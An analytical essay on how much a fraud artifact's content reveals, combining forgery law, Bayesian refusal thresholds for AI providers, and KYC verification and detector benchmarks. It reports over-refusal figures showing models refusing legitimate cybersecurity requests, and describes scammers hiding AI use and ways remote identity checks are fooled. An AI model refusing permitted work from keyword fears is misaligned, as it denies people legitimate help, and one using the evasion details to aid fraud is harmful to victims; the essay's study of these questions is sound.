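# How much the content of a fraud artifact reveals, from forged identity documents to friendly emails

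## What fraud artifacts are and where their falsity lies

A fraud artifact is any document, image, recording or message that someone makes to help deceive another person for gain. It can be a forged passport, a deepfake (synthetic image, video or audio of a person), an invoice in a real company's name, or a polite email. AI systems can now produce most of these on request, and the companies that run them have to decide which requests to refuse, often knowing little about who is asking. Their decisions depend partly on content-identifiability, which is how much an artifact's content raises the probability that it serves fraud when nothing is known about who asked for it or why.

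Suppose three users each ask such a system for something. The first wants an image of the photo page of a British passport in the name of Daniel Marsh. The second wants an invoice for £4,800 with the logo of a well-known courier company. The third wants a short, friendly email that asks a customer for an overdue payment and gives the account details.

A reviewer who sees only a passport image made by an image generator can be certain that no passport office issued it, because states don't issue passports that way. The image is therefore false about its origin, whoever the user is. The reviewer still can't tell what the image is for, since a film production may also need a passport, but there are few innocent explanations.

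The invoice is harder to judge because the courier company does send invoices, and someone in its accounts office, or a designer working on its stationery, might well ask for this one. Whether the invoice is false depends on requester authority, meaning whether the person asking has the right to issue a document in the name it carries. A reviewer who sees the logo has reason to question that authority but can't verify it from the logo.

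The reviewer can conclude almost nothing about the email. Businesses send such emails every day, and every sentence in this one could be true. It would be fraudulent if the debt did not exist or if the account belonged to someone other than the supplier, and the text does not show whether either is the case.

### The elements of fraud

In English law, under the UK Parliament's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a false representation and intend, by making it, to gain something or to cause another person a loss or a risk of loss. A representation counts as false when it is inaccurate or misleading and its maker is aware of that, or at least aware of the possibility. Gain and loss cover only money and other property, but the loss can be temporary.

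The elements of fraud are deception, intent, and gain or loss, but the gain or loss only has to be intended, according to the Home Office's notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006). The Home Office gives the example of phishing, in which someone posing as a bank emails large numbers of people to get their card and account numbers. The sender commits the offence by making the false claim with the necessary intent, even if nobody answers. A false representation to a machine also counts, which matters now that software carries out many identity checks.

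Apart from the falsehood itself, nearly everything on this list is a fact about a person's state of mind. Intent is not a property of a text or an image, so examining a file cannot reveal it. The clearest example is the same Act's treatment of tools. It prohibits possessing, making or supplying "articles" for use in fraud, and an article can be a computer file. The Home Office's examples include templates for blank utility bills and draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays a small sum now for the promise of a large one later. But for possession, prosecutors must prove that the person meant someone to use the article in a fraud, though a general intention to commit fraud is enough. A graphic designer who has the same template on a laptop without any such intention does not commit the possession offence.

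Forgery similarly depends on the maker's intent. UK Parliament's *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* (1981) requires the maker of a false document to intend that somebody will accept it as genuine. *Forgery*, a chapter of Ormerod and Laird's criminal law textbook (2021), explains that the maker must also intend that the person who accepts it will act on it to their own or someone else's prejudice. Both intentions must exist when the document is made. Ormerod and Laird give the example of a person who makes an honest photocopy, later notices that it could pass for the original, and decides to use it that way. On their reading, the copy is not a forgery, but an identical copy would be one if its maker had planned the deception from the start.

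The law makes an exception for a few kinds of object that hardly anyone has an honest reason to make, and does not require proof of a fraudulent purpose. According to *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, making a counterfeit banknote without lawful authority or excuse is an offence even if the maker never means to pass it. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for a maker who does. Parliament has similarly made it an offence to possess a false identity document without reasonable excuse.

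### False documents and false statements

Lawyers have long distinguished between a false statement, which is an untrue claim in a document whose origin may be genuine, and a false document, which misstates its own origin. Ormerod and Laird give the example of a job applicant who has invented some qualifications. If the applicant lists them in a letter of application, the letter contains a lie but is still what it appears to be, a letter from the applicant. If the applicant instead lists them in a reference written in a former employer's name, the reference is a forgery, because the employer did not write it.

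The courts say that a forged document must "tell a lie about itself", and section 9 of the UK's 1981 Act lists the ways it can do so. Most involve a document that appears to come from someone who did not make or authorise it. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, explained the idea in terms of two messages. A cheque conveys that it is a cheque and gives an instruction to pay a certain sum. Forgery falsifies the message about what the document is, and the victim then acts on the instruction.

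American courts draw much the same line, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Gilbert v. United States* (1962). An accountant had endorsed two tax refund cheques with his clients' names, followed by his own name and the word "Trustee". The Court held that signing as somebody's agent without authority was not forgery under the federal statute. It borrowed a lower court's formula that the falsity in such cases lies "in the representation of facts, not in the genuineness of execution". English statute instead treats a document as false if it wrongly appears to have another person's authority behind it. The two legal systems therefore differ on requester authority, which the reviewer of the courier invoice could not see.

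The type of document also doesn't determine where the falsity lies. ZambiaLII, an online library of Zambian law, reports an appeal over a petrol delivery invoice whose details may have been untrue. The court held that a document which is what it purports to be does not become a forgery merely because it contains false statements. The same invoice would have been a false document if an outsider had produced it in the petrol station's name.

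The distinction between a forgery and a written lie is not always clear. In *Donnelly* (1984), a jeweller signed a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, as part of a plan to defraud insurers. Although he was the jeweller he claimed to be and the signature was his own, the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for forgery because the certificate purported to follow an examination that never happened. Another panel later thought the decision wrong, but in 2001 the court kept it and limited it to documents that nobody can properly make unless certain circumstances exist. Ormerod and Laird are unpersuaded. They argue that a letter falsely claiming a first-class degree also presupposes circumstances that never existed, and that if such a letter is a forgery, so is every written lie.

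### Why artifacts form a range

The distinction between a false origin and a false statement explains much of the difference between the passport and the email. A reviewer can sometimes detect a false origin from content alone, because the content names the supposed maker and the reviewer knows someone else is at the keyboard. The reviewer can detect a false statement only with facts from outside the document, such as whether the petrol arrived.

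The location of the falsehood does not fully explain how much an artifact's content reveals. Ormerod and Laird cite an old case, *Cade* (1914), in which the forged document was a letter that appeared to come from an employee and asked the employer for money. In law that letter was as much a false document as a forged passport, but an honest employee could have written the same words. It was false because someone other than the employee wrote it. So it also matters how many people could honestly make the artifact. A passport can honestly come from only one state authority, a company's invoice from anyone the company authorises, and a letter asking for money from anybody.

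The main kinds of artifact are listed below, roughly from those with the fewest honest makers to those with the most. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks a bank or platform makes before opening an account.

| Kind of artifact | Who can honestly originate it | What the content leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and deepfake KYC material | A state authority; for a selfie, the real person in front of a camera | Whether the image is meant for an identity check or for something like a film or a training course |
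| Filled-in certificates and bank records | The university, registry or bank, through its own systems | Whether anyone will present it as real |
| Branded invoices and notices | Anyone acting for the company or agency | Whether the user has that authority, and whether the particulars are true |
| Impersonating messages | The person or body named as sender | Whether the user is that sender |
| Ordinary correspondence | Anyone | Nearly everything that matters |

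The order in the table is a tendency, and the kinds of artifact overlap. A message in a tax office's name that demands payment in gift cards reveals more than most branded invoices do, although it is lower in the table. A passport page with "SPECIMEN" printed across it reveals less than its place at the top suggests. An employer's reference comes from an issuer, as a certificate does, but looks like ordinary correspondence. These differences can't be read directly as probabilities, because a feature that looks damning may still be common in honest requests.

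One fraud can also use artifacts from several parts of the range. In *More* (1987) a man got hold of a cheque made out to an M.R. Jessell, opened a building society account in the name of Mark Richard Jessell, and later withdrew money with a form signed in that name. The House of Lords quashed his forgery conviction over the form because it came from the person who had opened the account, as it appeared to. Once a fraudster has passed the identity check, much of the later paperwork may be genuine as to its origin.

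### Images in place of originals

Generated images matter more because people who rely on documents often no longer ask for the paper. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives everyday examples: people prove their identity with a photo of a passport, banks accept images of cheques, employers reimburse staff based on photographed receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in pictures. The note contains no figures on how often people abuse these practices.

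Fraudsters relied on copies long before AI. Ormerod and Laird describe a debtor who photocopied a forged receipt and sent the copy to his creditor, and a man who made a false bill of lading (a shipping document) just so he could fax it. Neither recipient had the original to examine. An image generator can now produce what looks like a copy of a document that never existed on paper.

How convincing the results are depends on who checks them. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of publicly available image models and found that they could imitate the surface look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. He concludes that the risk of forensically convincing forgeries may be overestimated. That is reassuring where the recipient runs forensic checks, but much less so where an expenses clerk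 glances at a photo of a lunch receipt. The tools have also improved since his paper appeared in January. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) lists dense text among the things its new model renders much better, and bank statements consist mostly of dense text.

Pictures of damage don't fit the legal categories well. Debevoise shows a photo of a slightly damaged car beside an AI-altered version in which the damage is far worse. The altered picture misrepresents both the car's condition and itself, since it appears to be an unedited photograph. But a request to make a dent look deeper mentions no issuer and includes no logo, so a reviewer has little evidence of fraud.

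### Three points of inspection

Someone can examine the request for an artifact, the generated output, or the artifact when it reaches the intended victim. Different information is available at each stage.

The AI provider sees both the request and the output. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes checks on both for a video generator. Safety models examine the user's prompt, and the system can block it before generating anything. Other checks run on the finished video frames and on transcripts of the audio. A request can reveal more than the artifact, for instance when a user asks for a selfie that will pass a crypto exchange's identity check, but a careful fraudster leaves out the purpose. The output can also reveal what a vague prompt hid, such as a real state's crest on what the user had called a "travel card".

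The recipient sees neither the prompt nor the user's earlier attempts. The artifact may also differ from what the provider saw, because the sender can take a harmless-looking layout and add the name and amounts in another program. But the recipient knows things no provider can know, such as whether anyone ordered the goods, and can ask for more evidence. Debevoise suggests that insurers request several photos from different angles with a reference object for scale, insist on original files or paper, or have an adjuster direct the claimant's camera over a live video call. Most of these measures bring in new evidence rather than extract more from the first image. They also take up honest claimants' time, and the firm warns insurers not to overcorrect so far that they delay or deny legitimate claims.

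Recipients can also run software that looks for signs of AI generation. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces AIGDoc, a dataset for research on detecting AI-generated document images. How strongly a sign of AI generation points to fraud depends on the kind of artifact. A synthetic passport photo in a bank account application has almost no innocent explanation, but an AI-written payment reminder has many, because honest businesses draft theirs with the same tools.

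## How to measure what content alone reveals

Anyone measuring content-identifiability first has to decide which probability to estimate: that an artifact serves a fraud, that it is a false document, or that an AI system made it. People often confuse these, but an artifact can have almost any combination of the three properties. A provider that tries to prevent fraud by refusing requests needs to estimate the probability that the artifact serves a fraud.

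### Fraudulent, false, or made by AI

Suppose a supplier has a chatbot write an email asking a customer to pay for goods that the supplier never intends to send. The email serves a fraud, and an AI system wrote it. But it isn't a false document, because it comes from exactly the company it appears to come from. Other cases give other combinations:

| Case | Does it serve fraud? | Is it a false document? | Did AI make it? |
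|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email about goods it will never send | Yes | No | Yes |
| An impostor opens a bank account with a photo of a stolen, genuine passport | Yes | No | No |
| A forger designs a bank statement by hand to get a loan | Yes | Yes | No |
| A props department generates a passport page for a film | No | Yes | Yes |
| A plumber has a chatbot write a reminder about a real debt | No | No | Yes |

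A bank that checks only for forged documents would accept the stolen passport, and one that checks only for AI-generated images would also accept the forger's bank statement.

Real scam groups produce several of these combinations at once. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a network of accounts operating from Poipet, Cambodia. Its members had used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports and legal notices, translate messages to their targets, and draft announcements for their own staff. AI helped with all of these, but the staff announcements were not false documents and did not deceive any victims.

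Scammers also try to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes Cambodian groups that told the model to remove em dashes from its output, possibly because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. A recipient who screens for AI-written text might miss those messages but would flag the plumber.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which here means the number of fraudulent requests for each honest one. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%. In odds form the rule is:

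**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of all requests that serve fraud. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a feature occurs in fraudulent requests divided by its rate in honest ones. The posterior odds are the odds of fraud among requests with the feature, and dividing them by one plus themselves gives the probability of fraud. Content-identifiability is the likelihood ratio of an artifact's content. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of fraud, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 means the content reveals nothing about fraud.

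Two examples with invented figures show how much the likelihood ratio can differ between AI-written payment emails and synthetic passport photos. Suppose that AI tools write 60% of fraudulent payment emails and 50% of honest ones. The ratio is then 1.2, and a perfect AI detector would barely change a recipient's estimate of whether an email is fraudulent. Now suppose that 10% of the fraudulent passport photos that reach a bank are AI-generated, compared with one in 100,000 of the honest ones. The ratio is then 10,000, although the detector is no more accurate than in the first example.

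The same artifact can have different likelihood ratios in different populations. A synthetic passport page is much stronger evidence of fraud when it is sent to a bank than when it is requested from an image generator, because filmmakers ask image generators for props but don't submit them to banks.

A reviewer can multiply the ratios of several features, but only if the features are independent both among fraudsters and among honest users. A courier company's logo and its registered address nearly always appear together on an invoice, so multiplying their ratios would count much the same evidence twice.

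### An illustrative population

These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. An AI provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are for filled-in passports, 20,000 are for invoices with a real company's branding, and 979,000 are for ordinary correspondence.

| Kind of request | Fraudulent | Honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud | Honest requests refused per fraud stopped |
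|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in passports | 600 | 400 | about 580 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Branded invoices | 1,000 | 19,000 | about 20 | 5% | 19 |
| Ordinary correspondence | 979 | 978,021 | about 0.39 | 0.1% | 999 |

In total there are 2,579 fraudulent requests and 997,421 honest ones, so the base rate of fraud is about 0.26% and the prior odds are about 1 to 387.

Passport requests make up 600 of the 2,579 fraudulent requests (23.3%) and 400 of the 997,421 honest ones (0.04%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 580. Multiplying that by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 1.5, or three fraudulent requests for every two honest ones, which is a 60% probability of fraud. The same steps produce the other two rows.

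The last column shows how many honest users a provider would turn away for each fraudulent request it turned away, if it refused every request of that kind. "Stopped" means only that this provider refused, and the fraudster may still get the artifact elsewhere.

Ordinary correspondence has a ratio below 1, so learning that a request is for an ordinary letter makes fraud less likely. Yet more of the fraudulent requests are for correspondence than for passports, and a provider that blocked every passport request would still have answered 77% of the fraudulent requests. The fraudulent letters are hard to find because they are mixed in with almost a million honest ones.

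The probability of fraud also depends on how common fraud is, so a high likelihood ratio alone is not enough to conclude that a request is fraudulent. If there were a tenth as many fraudulent requests of each kind and just as many honest ones, the ratios would not change, but the probability of fraud would fall from 60% to 13% for a passport and from 5% to about 0.5% for an invoice.

### When refusal is worth its cost

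Whether a provider should refuse a request with a 5% probability of fraud also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent, *B* the loss from refusing an honest request, and *H* the expected harm of a fraud if the provider helps. Let *u*, the prevented share, be the fraction of that harm that a refusal prevents.

If the provider complies, the expected harm is *pH*. If it refuses, honest users bear an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and an expected harm of *p*(1 − *u*)*H* happens anyway. Refusal is better when its total is smaller, which simplifies to (1 − *p*)*B* < *puH*. Rearranged, the rule is:

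**refuse when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *uH*)**

This adapts a standard result about decisions with unequal costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the result to the computer scientist Charles Elkan and gives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Here the cost of a false alarm is *B*, and the cost of a miss is *uH* rather than *H* because some of the harm would have occurred even after a refusal.

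The threshold for acting on suspected fraud can be far below 50%. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a paper on automatic filtering of malicious edits, gives the example of a bank that can be right to decline a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

If *B* = 1, *H* = 100 and *u* = 0.2, a fraud does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and refusing prevents a fifth of the fraud's harm. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The passports, at 60%, and the invoices, at 5%, are above it, though the invoices only narrowly, so the provider should refuse both. It should write the letters.

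If *u* is 0.1 instead, the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%, and the provider should produce the same invoices. Refusing all 20,000 of them still imposes a cost of 19,000 on honest users, but it prevents harm worth 10,000 instead of 20,000. The break-even point is *u* = 0.19. So the decision about these invoices depends on what refused fraudsters do next, which no one can learn from the invoices.

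In terms of the table's last column, the rule is to refuse when the number of honest requests refused per fraud stopped is less than *uH*/*B*. That limit is 20 when *u* is 0.2 and 10 when *u* is 0.1. The passports, at 0.67, stay under the limit unless *u* falls below about 0.007. The letters, at 999, would exceed it even if every refusal prevented the whole fraud, because the limit would then be only 100.

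#### Scores that are not probabilities

*p* would usually come from a classifier, whose score is not necessarily a probability. The rule needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 5% of the requests scored at 5% are fraudulent. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, explicitly requires calibrated estimates and contrasts them with scores that can only rank cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when probabilities are poorly calibrated or overconfident.

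A classifier might correctly rank passport requests as riskier than invoice requests, and invoice requests as riskier than letter requests, but still estimate a 5% chance of fraud for invoices when the true rate is 3%. If the provider refuses requests that score above 4.8%, it would then refuse thousands of people it should have helped. Calibrating the score requires past requests with known outcomes, and a provider seldom learns what a user did with an invoice.

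#### Responses between refusing and complying

The rule also assumes that the provider must either refuse or comply in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) criticises that assumption and describes training models to supply only safe content when a request has both honest and harmful uses.

For a branded invoice, a partial answer might be the same layout with a fictional company's name. Suppose an honest user loses 0.2 with this answer instead of 1 with a refusal, and that it prevents 10% of the harm where refusal prevents 20%. With *H* = 100 and a 5% chance of fraud, refusing is better than full compliance by 0.05 per request, and the partial answer is better by 0.31. The partial answer does better because 19 of every 20 people who ask are honest, and most of them get something useful. That advantage depends on the fictional name hindering fraudsters to some extent.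 If they can put the real name back in a minute with an image editor, the prevented share could be close to zero, and the partial answer would then be worse than full compliance.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody appears to have published measurements of the quantities that go into it for fraud artifacts.

Providers can at least count requests by type. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and ran a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. A provider could count requests for passports or branded invoices in the same way. That would give the number of requests in each row of the table, but not how many were fraudulent, because that depends on what the senders intended.

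The closest public figure on intent is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This ratio isn't a base rate, because it leaves out everyone who was doing neither. It matters for reading content because someone checking a suspicious message pastes the scammer's own words into the chat. If the estimate is right, as many as three quarters of the uses that involve scams may come from people trying to avoid one. *How to use AI to spot red flags in suspicious emails*, a local news report from K99.1FM, cites an OpenAI figure of about 25 million people a week who use AI chatbots to identify and avoid scams.

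The invented population may also contain too little fraud at the ordinary end. OpenAI found that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for relatively simple tasks such as translation. If ordinary correspondence made up 90% of fraudulent requests, rather than the 38% in the table, its likelihood ratio would be about 0.92, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing such a request. However, OpenAI could describe only the scammers it had caught, and those who write the blandest requests may be the hardest to catch.

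The harm *H* is no better known. OpenAI told The Hacker News that the full losses from the Poipet network were unknown. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets, and some mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. Even with an exact total, we could not tell how much of the loss to attribute to a passport image and how much to weeks of friendly messages.

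For *B*, researchers can count wrongful refusals but have not measured how much harm they do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested three models on legitimate requests from a sanctioned cybersecurity defence competition. The models refused 291 of 2,390, or 12.2%, and the rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one that its developer had built with a focus on safety. These figures measure how often honest users were refused in that setting, but not whether a refusal delayed a user by ten seconds or lost them the competition. To estimate *u*, researchers would have to find out what fraudsters did after being refused.

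### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Without measurements, the provider or the model has to estimate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave, and the company uses it in training. For borderline requests, it recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and asking what response would be best across all of them. Because many people with different purposes send Claude similar messages, its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

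Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 senders might want to hurt someone, but most are curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find and useful, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that request is more plainly for something harmful.

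The share of imagined senders who mean harm is *p*, the posterior probability, so this exercise removes the need to estimate a base rate and a likelihood ratio separately. In the constitution, Anthropic lists the probability of harm, the counterfactual impact of Claude's help, and the severity of the harm among the factors that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves. These correspond closely to *p*, *u* and *H*. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which in effect means that *B* is greater than zero.

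The advice also gives the right results at the extremes. Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. Under the formula, declining makes sense at one in 1,000 if the preventable harm *uH* is more than 999 times *B*, the loss from a wrongful refusal, and at one in a million if it is more than 999,999 times *B*. Help with a weapon capable of mass killing could plausibly meet that condition. In the invented population, a polite payment reminder is also fraudulent about once in 1,000 requests, but it falls far short of the first threshold because *uH* is only 20 times *B*.

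Conversely, Anthropic says Claude may help even when most senders have bad intentions, if the potential harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The formula gives the same result, since a small *uH* or a large *B* raises the threshold. Even the passports, at 60%, would be acceptable if *uH* were less than two thirds of *B*.

If a fraudster could easily get the same artifact elsewhere, *u* is close to zero, the threshold approaches 100%, and by the formula Claude should comply with nearly everyone. Anthropic does not go that far. It says that providing the step-by-step gas instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, even if the user could find them somewhere else. It also gives weight to whether Claude is the proximate cause of a harm, and holds that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility. The formula includes only consequences,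 not blame. People who think forging a passport is wrong even when another forger is available will see this as a defect.

#### The objection that the population is a guess

The obvious weakness of the exercise is that nobody has seen the 1,000 senders. A model answering a message normally has no record of who else has sent it or what they did next, so it has to judge from the wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that models can do this badly. The models it tested refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning that avoided those words. Both attackers and defenders use this vocabulary, but the models behaved as though it were much rarer among honest users than it is.

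Asking experts is an alternative, though it still involves guesswork. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), cybersecurity specialists rated requests on five dimensions, ignoring what the user claimed to intend. One dimension is how often legitimate users would be expected to make such a request. The researchers describe their framework as a synthesis of expert judgment and do not claim that it measures anything objectively.

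Linder and colleagues' frequency dimension also covers only half of a likelihood ratio, namely how often legitimate users make a request. They suggest that a request legitimate users rarely make may be more likely to be malicious, but that holds only if malicious users make it more often than legitimate users do. For example, legitimate users rarely ask for a land deed in the name of a fictional medieval duke, but fraudsters have even less use for one.

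An error in the guess matters more when the request is close to the threshold. With *B* = 1, *H* = 100 and *u* = 0.2, the provider should refuse any kind of request that has fewer than 20 honest senders per fraudster. For passports the invented figure is 0.67, so somebody who guessed 10 would be wrong by a factor of 15 but still make the right decision. For ordinary letters the figure is 999, and a guess could be too low by a factor of almost 50 before it led to a wrongful refusal. For invoices it is 19, so an error of about 5% is enough to reverse the decision. Imagining the senders therefore works well for artifacts whose content reveals a great deal or almost nothing, but for branded invoices and similar documents the provider needs real data or some evidence about the person asking.

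Even better data can mislead a provider, because its policy changes who sends the message. Suppose a provider refuses all passport requests and fraudsters stop asking. A year later, most remaining requests come from film-makers and teachers, and the measured share of fraud has dropped from 60% to perhaps 3%. That is below the threshold, so the provider starts to comply, and the fraudsters return. To avoid this cycle, the provider has to estimate who would send the message if it were known to comply, which its own records cannot show while it is still refusing.

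## Identity documents and deepfake verification material

Passports, driving licences and similar documents are the easiest fraud artifacts to identify because only governments may issue them. The company that runs an image model therefore knows that any realistic, completed passport the model produces falsely appears to be government-issued, whoever asked for it.

A bank has the harder task of deciding whether a customer's photo shows a real passport, which can be difficult even for specialists. The AI provider only has to notice that its model has drawn a passport, regardless of how good the forgery is.

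The format of identity documents also makes it much easier for a filter to learn to recognise a driving licence than a dishonest request for payment. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents and ways to detect them, notes that these documents have rigid layouts with fixed fields, and that genuine examples of one type differ little from each other.

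Requests to edit a real document need more care. Someone who asks the model to cover the number on their own passport before sending it to a landlord is behaving sensibly, but someone who asks it to change the date of birth is asking for a false document. The provider can see both the old date and the new one, while a recipient sees only the new one.

A false identity document isn't always used for fraud, even when its user wants to deceive someone. A 17-year-old who wants a fake driving licence to get into a bar means to mislead the doorman but will pay for the drinks. A provider that counted only fraud would therefore find a lower share of bad requests than one that counted every unlawful use.

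### The steps of a remote identity check

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges generally ask new customers for government-issued identification, and many accept a scan or a photo, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026). These know-your-customer (KYC) checks vary, but a full remote check usually has five steps.

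1. **Document image.** The customer photographs a document or uploads a file, and software checks that the picture is complete and legible. This shows only that the customer has an image of such a document.
2. **Data extraction.** Software reads the name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. Passports repeat most of these in lines of machine-readable characters at the foot of the photo page, so the software can compare the two versions with each other and with the application form. This establishes what the document claims about its holder, and whether the claims are consistent.
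3. **Authenticity tests.** Software or a human examiner looks at the fonts, layout, background patterns and security features to judge whether a state issued the document and whether anyone has altered it since. A single photo is often poor evidence of this. Vinogradov reports that Singapore's financial regulator suggests asking for a short video in which the customer tilts the document, because a real hologram changes with the angle.
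4. **Selfie match.** Software compares the customer's face with the portrait on the document, to establish that the customer is the holder. Someone using a stolen passport should fail here, even though the passport is genuine.
5. **Liveness test.** The customer may have to turn their head or follow a prompt on the screen. The aim is to establish that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment, instead of a photo, a mask or a recording.

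Together, the steps are meant to show that the person at the camera is the person the state issued the document to. Each proves little without the others. For example, a forger who puts their own face on a false passport will pass both the selfie match and the liveness test, and only the authenticity tests can catch the fraud.

Many recent passports also contain a chip with digitally signed data. Das and colleagues note that chips resist visual forgery, but that reading one requires suitable equipment and doesn't suit many remote checks. No verification step reveals what the customer wants the account for, so someone can pass with their own passport and then hand the account to a money launderer.

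### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack on an identity check, someone holds a false document or an imitation of a face up to a real camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds prepared images or video into the check in place of the live camera feed.

Many detectors check for traces of printing and photography. A photo of a screen often shows wavy interference patterns, and a photo of a printed copy may show the printer's dots. A file injected in place of the camera's feed may show neither. Liveness tests have a related weakness because they rely on the video coming from the camera. Verifiers therefore need evidence about where an image came from as well as what it shows.

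Das and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which 26 teams tried to detect digitally manipulated identity documents. Existing detectors had average error rates of roughly 24% to 31% on documents with edited text and 37% to 58% on documents with swapped faces. Guessing would give 50%. The better entries improved on those detectors, but no team's system could reliably locate carefully blended changes to small text fields.

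An AI provider can't tell from a generated passport whether the user plans an attack, or which kind. The user could print the image or submit the file directly.

### What Vinogradov's image models got wrong

Vinogradov wanted to know what someone without special skills could do with publicly available tools. He tested models including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen, Kandinsky and Nano-Banana, without training or adapting them.

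He first asked the models to generate complete documents from a written description. They produced garbled text, misshapen fingers, and cards too clean to look used. Several added bears to Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has a bear on it.

He then gave the models more source material. In one test, he asked them to place a clean template in an ordinary scene, as if someone had photographed the document on a table. In others, he asked them to replace the portrait or add a few lines of text in a matching style. The models kept the general layout and colours but smoothed away fine background patterns, made tiny print unreadable, and changed parts of the document he had told them to leave alone.

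His explanation is that the models imitated the design of an identity document without the physical traces of its manufacture. Laser engraving, inkjet and offset printing each leave their own texture, and some inks glitter under ordinary light. When he asked for a portrait that looked laser-engraved, he got something closer to a grey digital photo with artificial grain.

This is good evidence about how the models failed, but it doesn't show how often a bank would have noticed the failures. Vinogradov examined selected examples by eye, calculated no error rates, and did not submit the images to a working verification system. He also warns that blur, compression and poor lighting can hide the details an examiner needs, and that determined forgers can process an image further.

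Forgers may also not ask a model for a whole document. OnlyFake, a website that sold images of false identity documents, said it used "neural networks". Vinogradov suspects that it relied mainly on ready-made templates and used generative AI, if at all, for things like portraits and signatures. Das and colleagues call its products AI-generated, while the U.S. Attorney's Office, which prosecuted its operator, doesn't mention AI in its account of the case. So it is unclear how much AI contributed to the best-known business of this kind.

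### The gap between benchmarks and deployment

Das and colleagues, in a July 2026 survey, are more worried, mainly because of the state of detection. They describe a "Reality Gap" between the conditions in which researchers test detectors and those in which banks use them. Most public test sets consist of mock-ups because privacy law makes it hard to share images of real documents. The test sets also tend to leave out injected images and documents generated entirely by AI.

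Test results can therefore overstate how well a detector works. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine documents. One system in the survey scored 0% on a public test set it had not seen. In two competitions that tested detectors on unfamiliar data, the reported rates were 11.34% and 21.87%.

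For their own test, the researchers used generative editing to change the names and faces on document templates, printed 140 false cards on plastic, and photographed each with four devices. They tested nine publicly available systems on these 560 images and 136 images of genuine documents. At their default settings, the systems accepted between 24% and 37% of the fake images. When the researchers tightened the settings until only 1% of fakes got through, every system rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

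Likelihood ratios show how little some of these warnings are worth. Here the ratio is how many times more often a system flags a fake card than a genuine one, so it measures evidence that a document is false, which is a separate matter from fraud. These are calculated from the default settings:

| System | Fakes flagged | Genuine documents flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3% | 2.9% | about 24 |
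| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 5.9% | about 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 17.6% | about 4 |
| EdgeDoc, a specialised forgery detector | 69.3% | 76.5% | about 0.9 |

GPT-5 flagged fake documents at 11 times the rate of genuine ones. If one in every 100 documents a bank receives is fake, about nine in ten of those it flagged would still be genuine. EdgeDoc flagged genuine documents slightly more often than fakes, so in this test its warning was, if anything, weak evidence that a document was real.

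The test has limits. Four photos of the same card are not four independent forgeries, and because the cards were physical, the results don't apply directly to injected files. The systems were publicly available and may be worse than those banks buy. Das and colleagues report that detectors trained on large private collections did significantly better in competitions than those trained on public data. By the time of the test in June 2026, OpenAI and Google had released newer models than the ones in the table.

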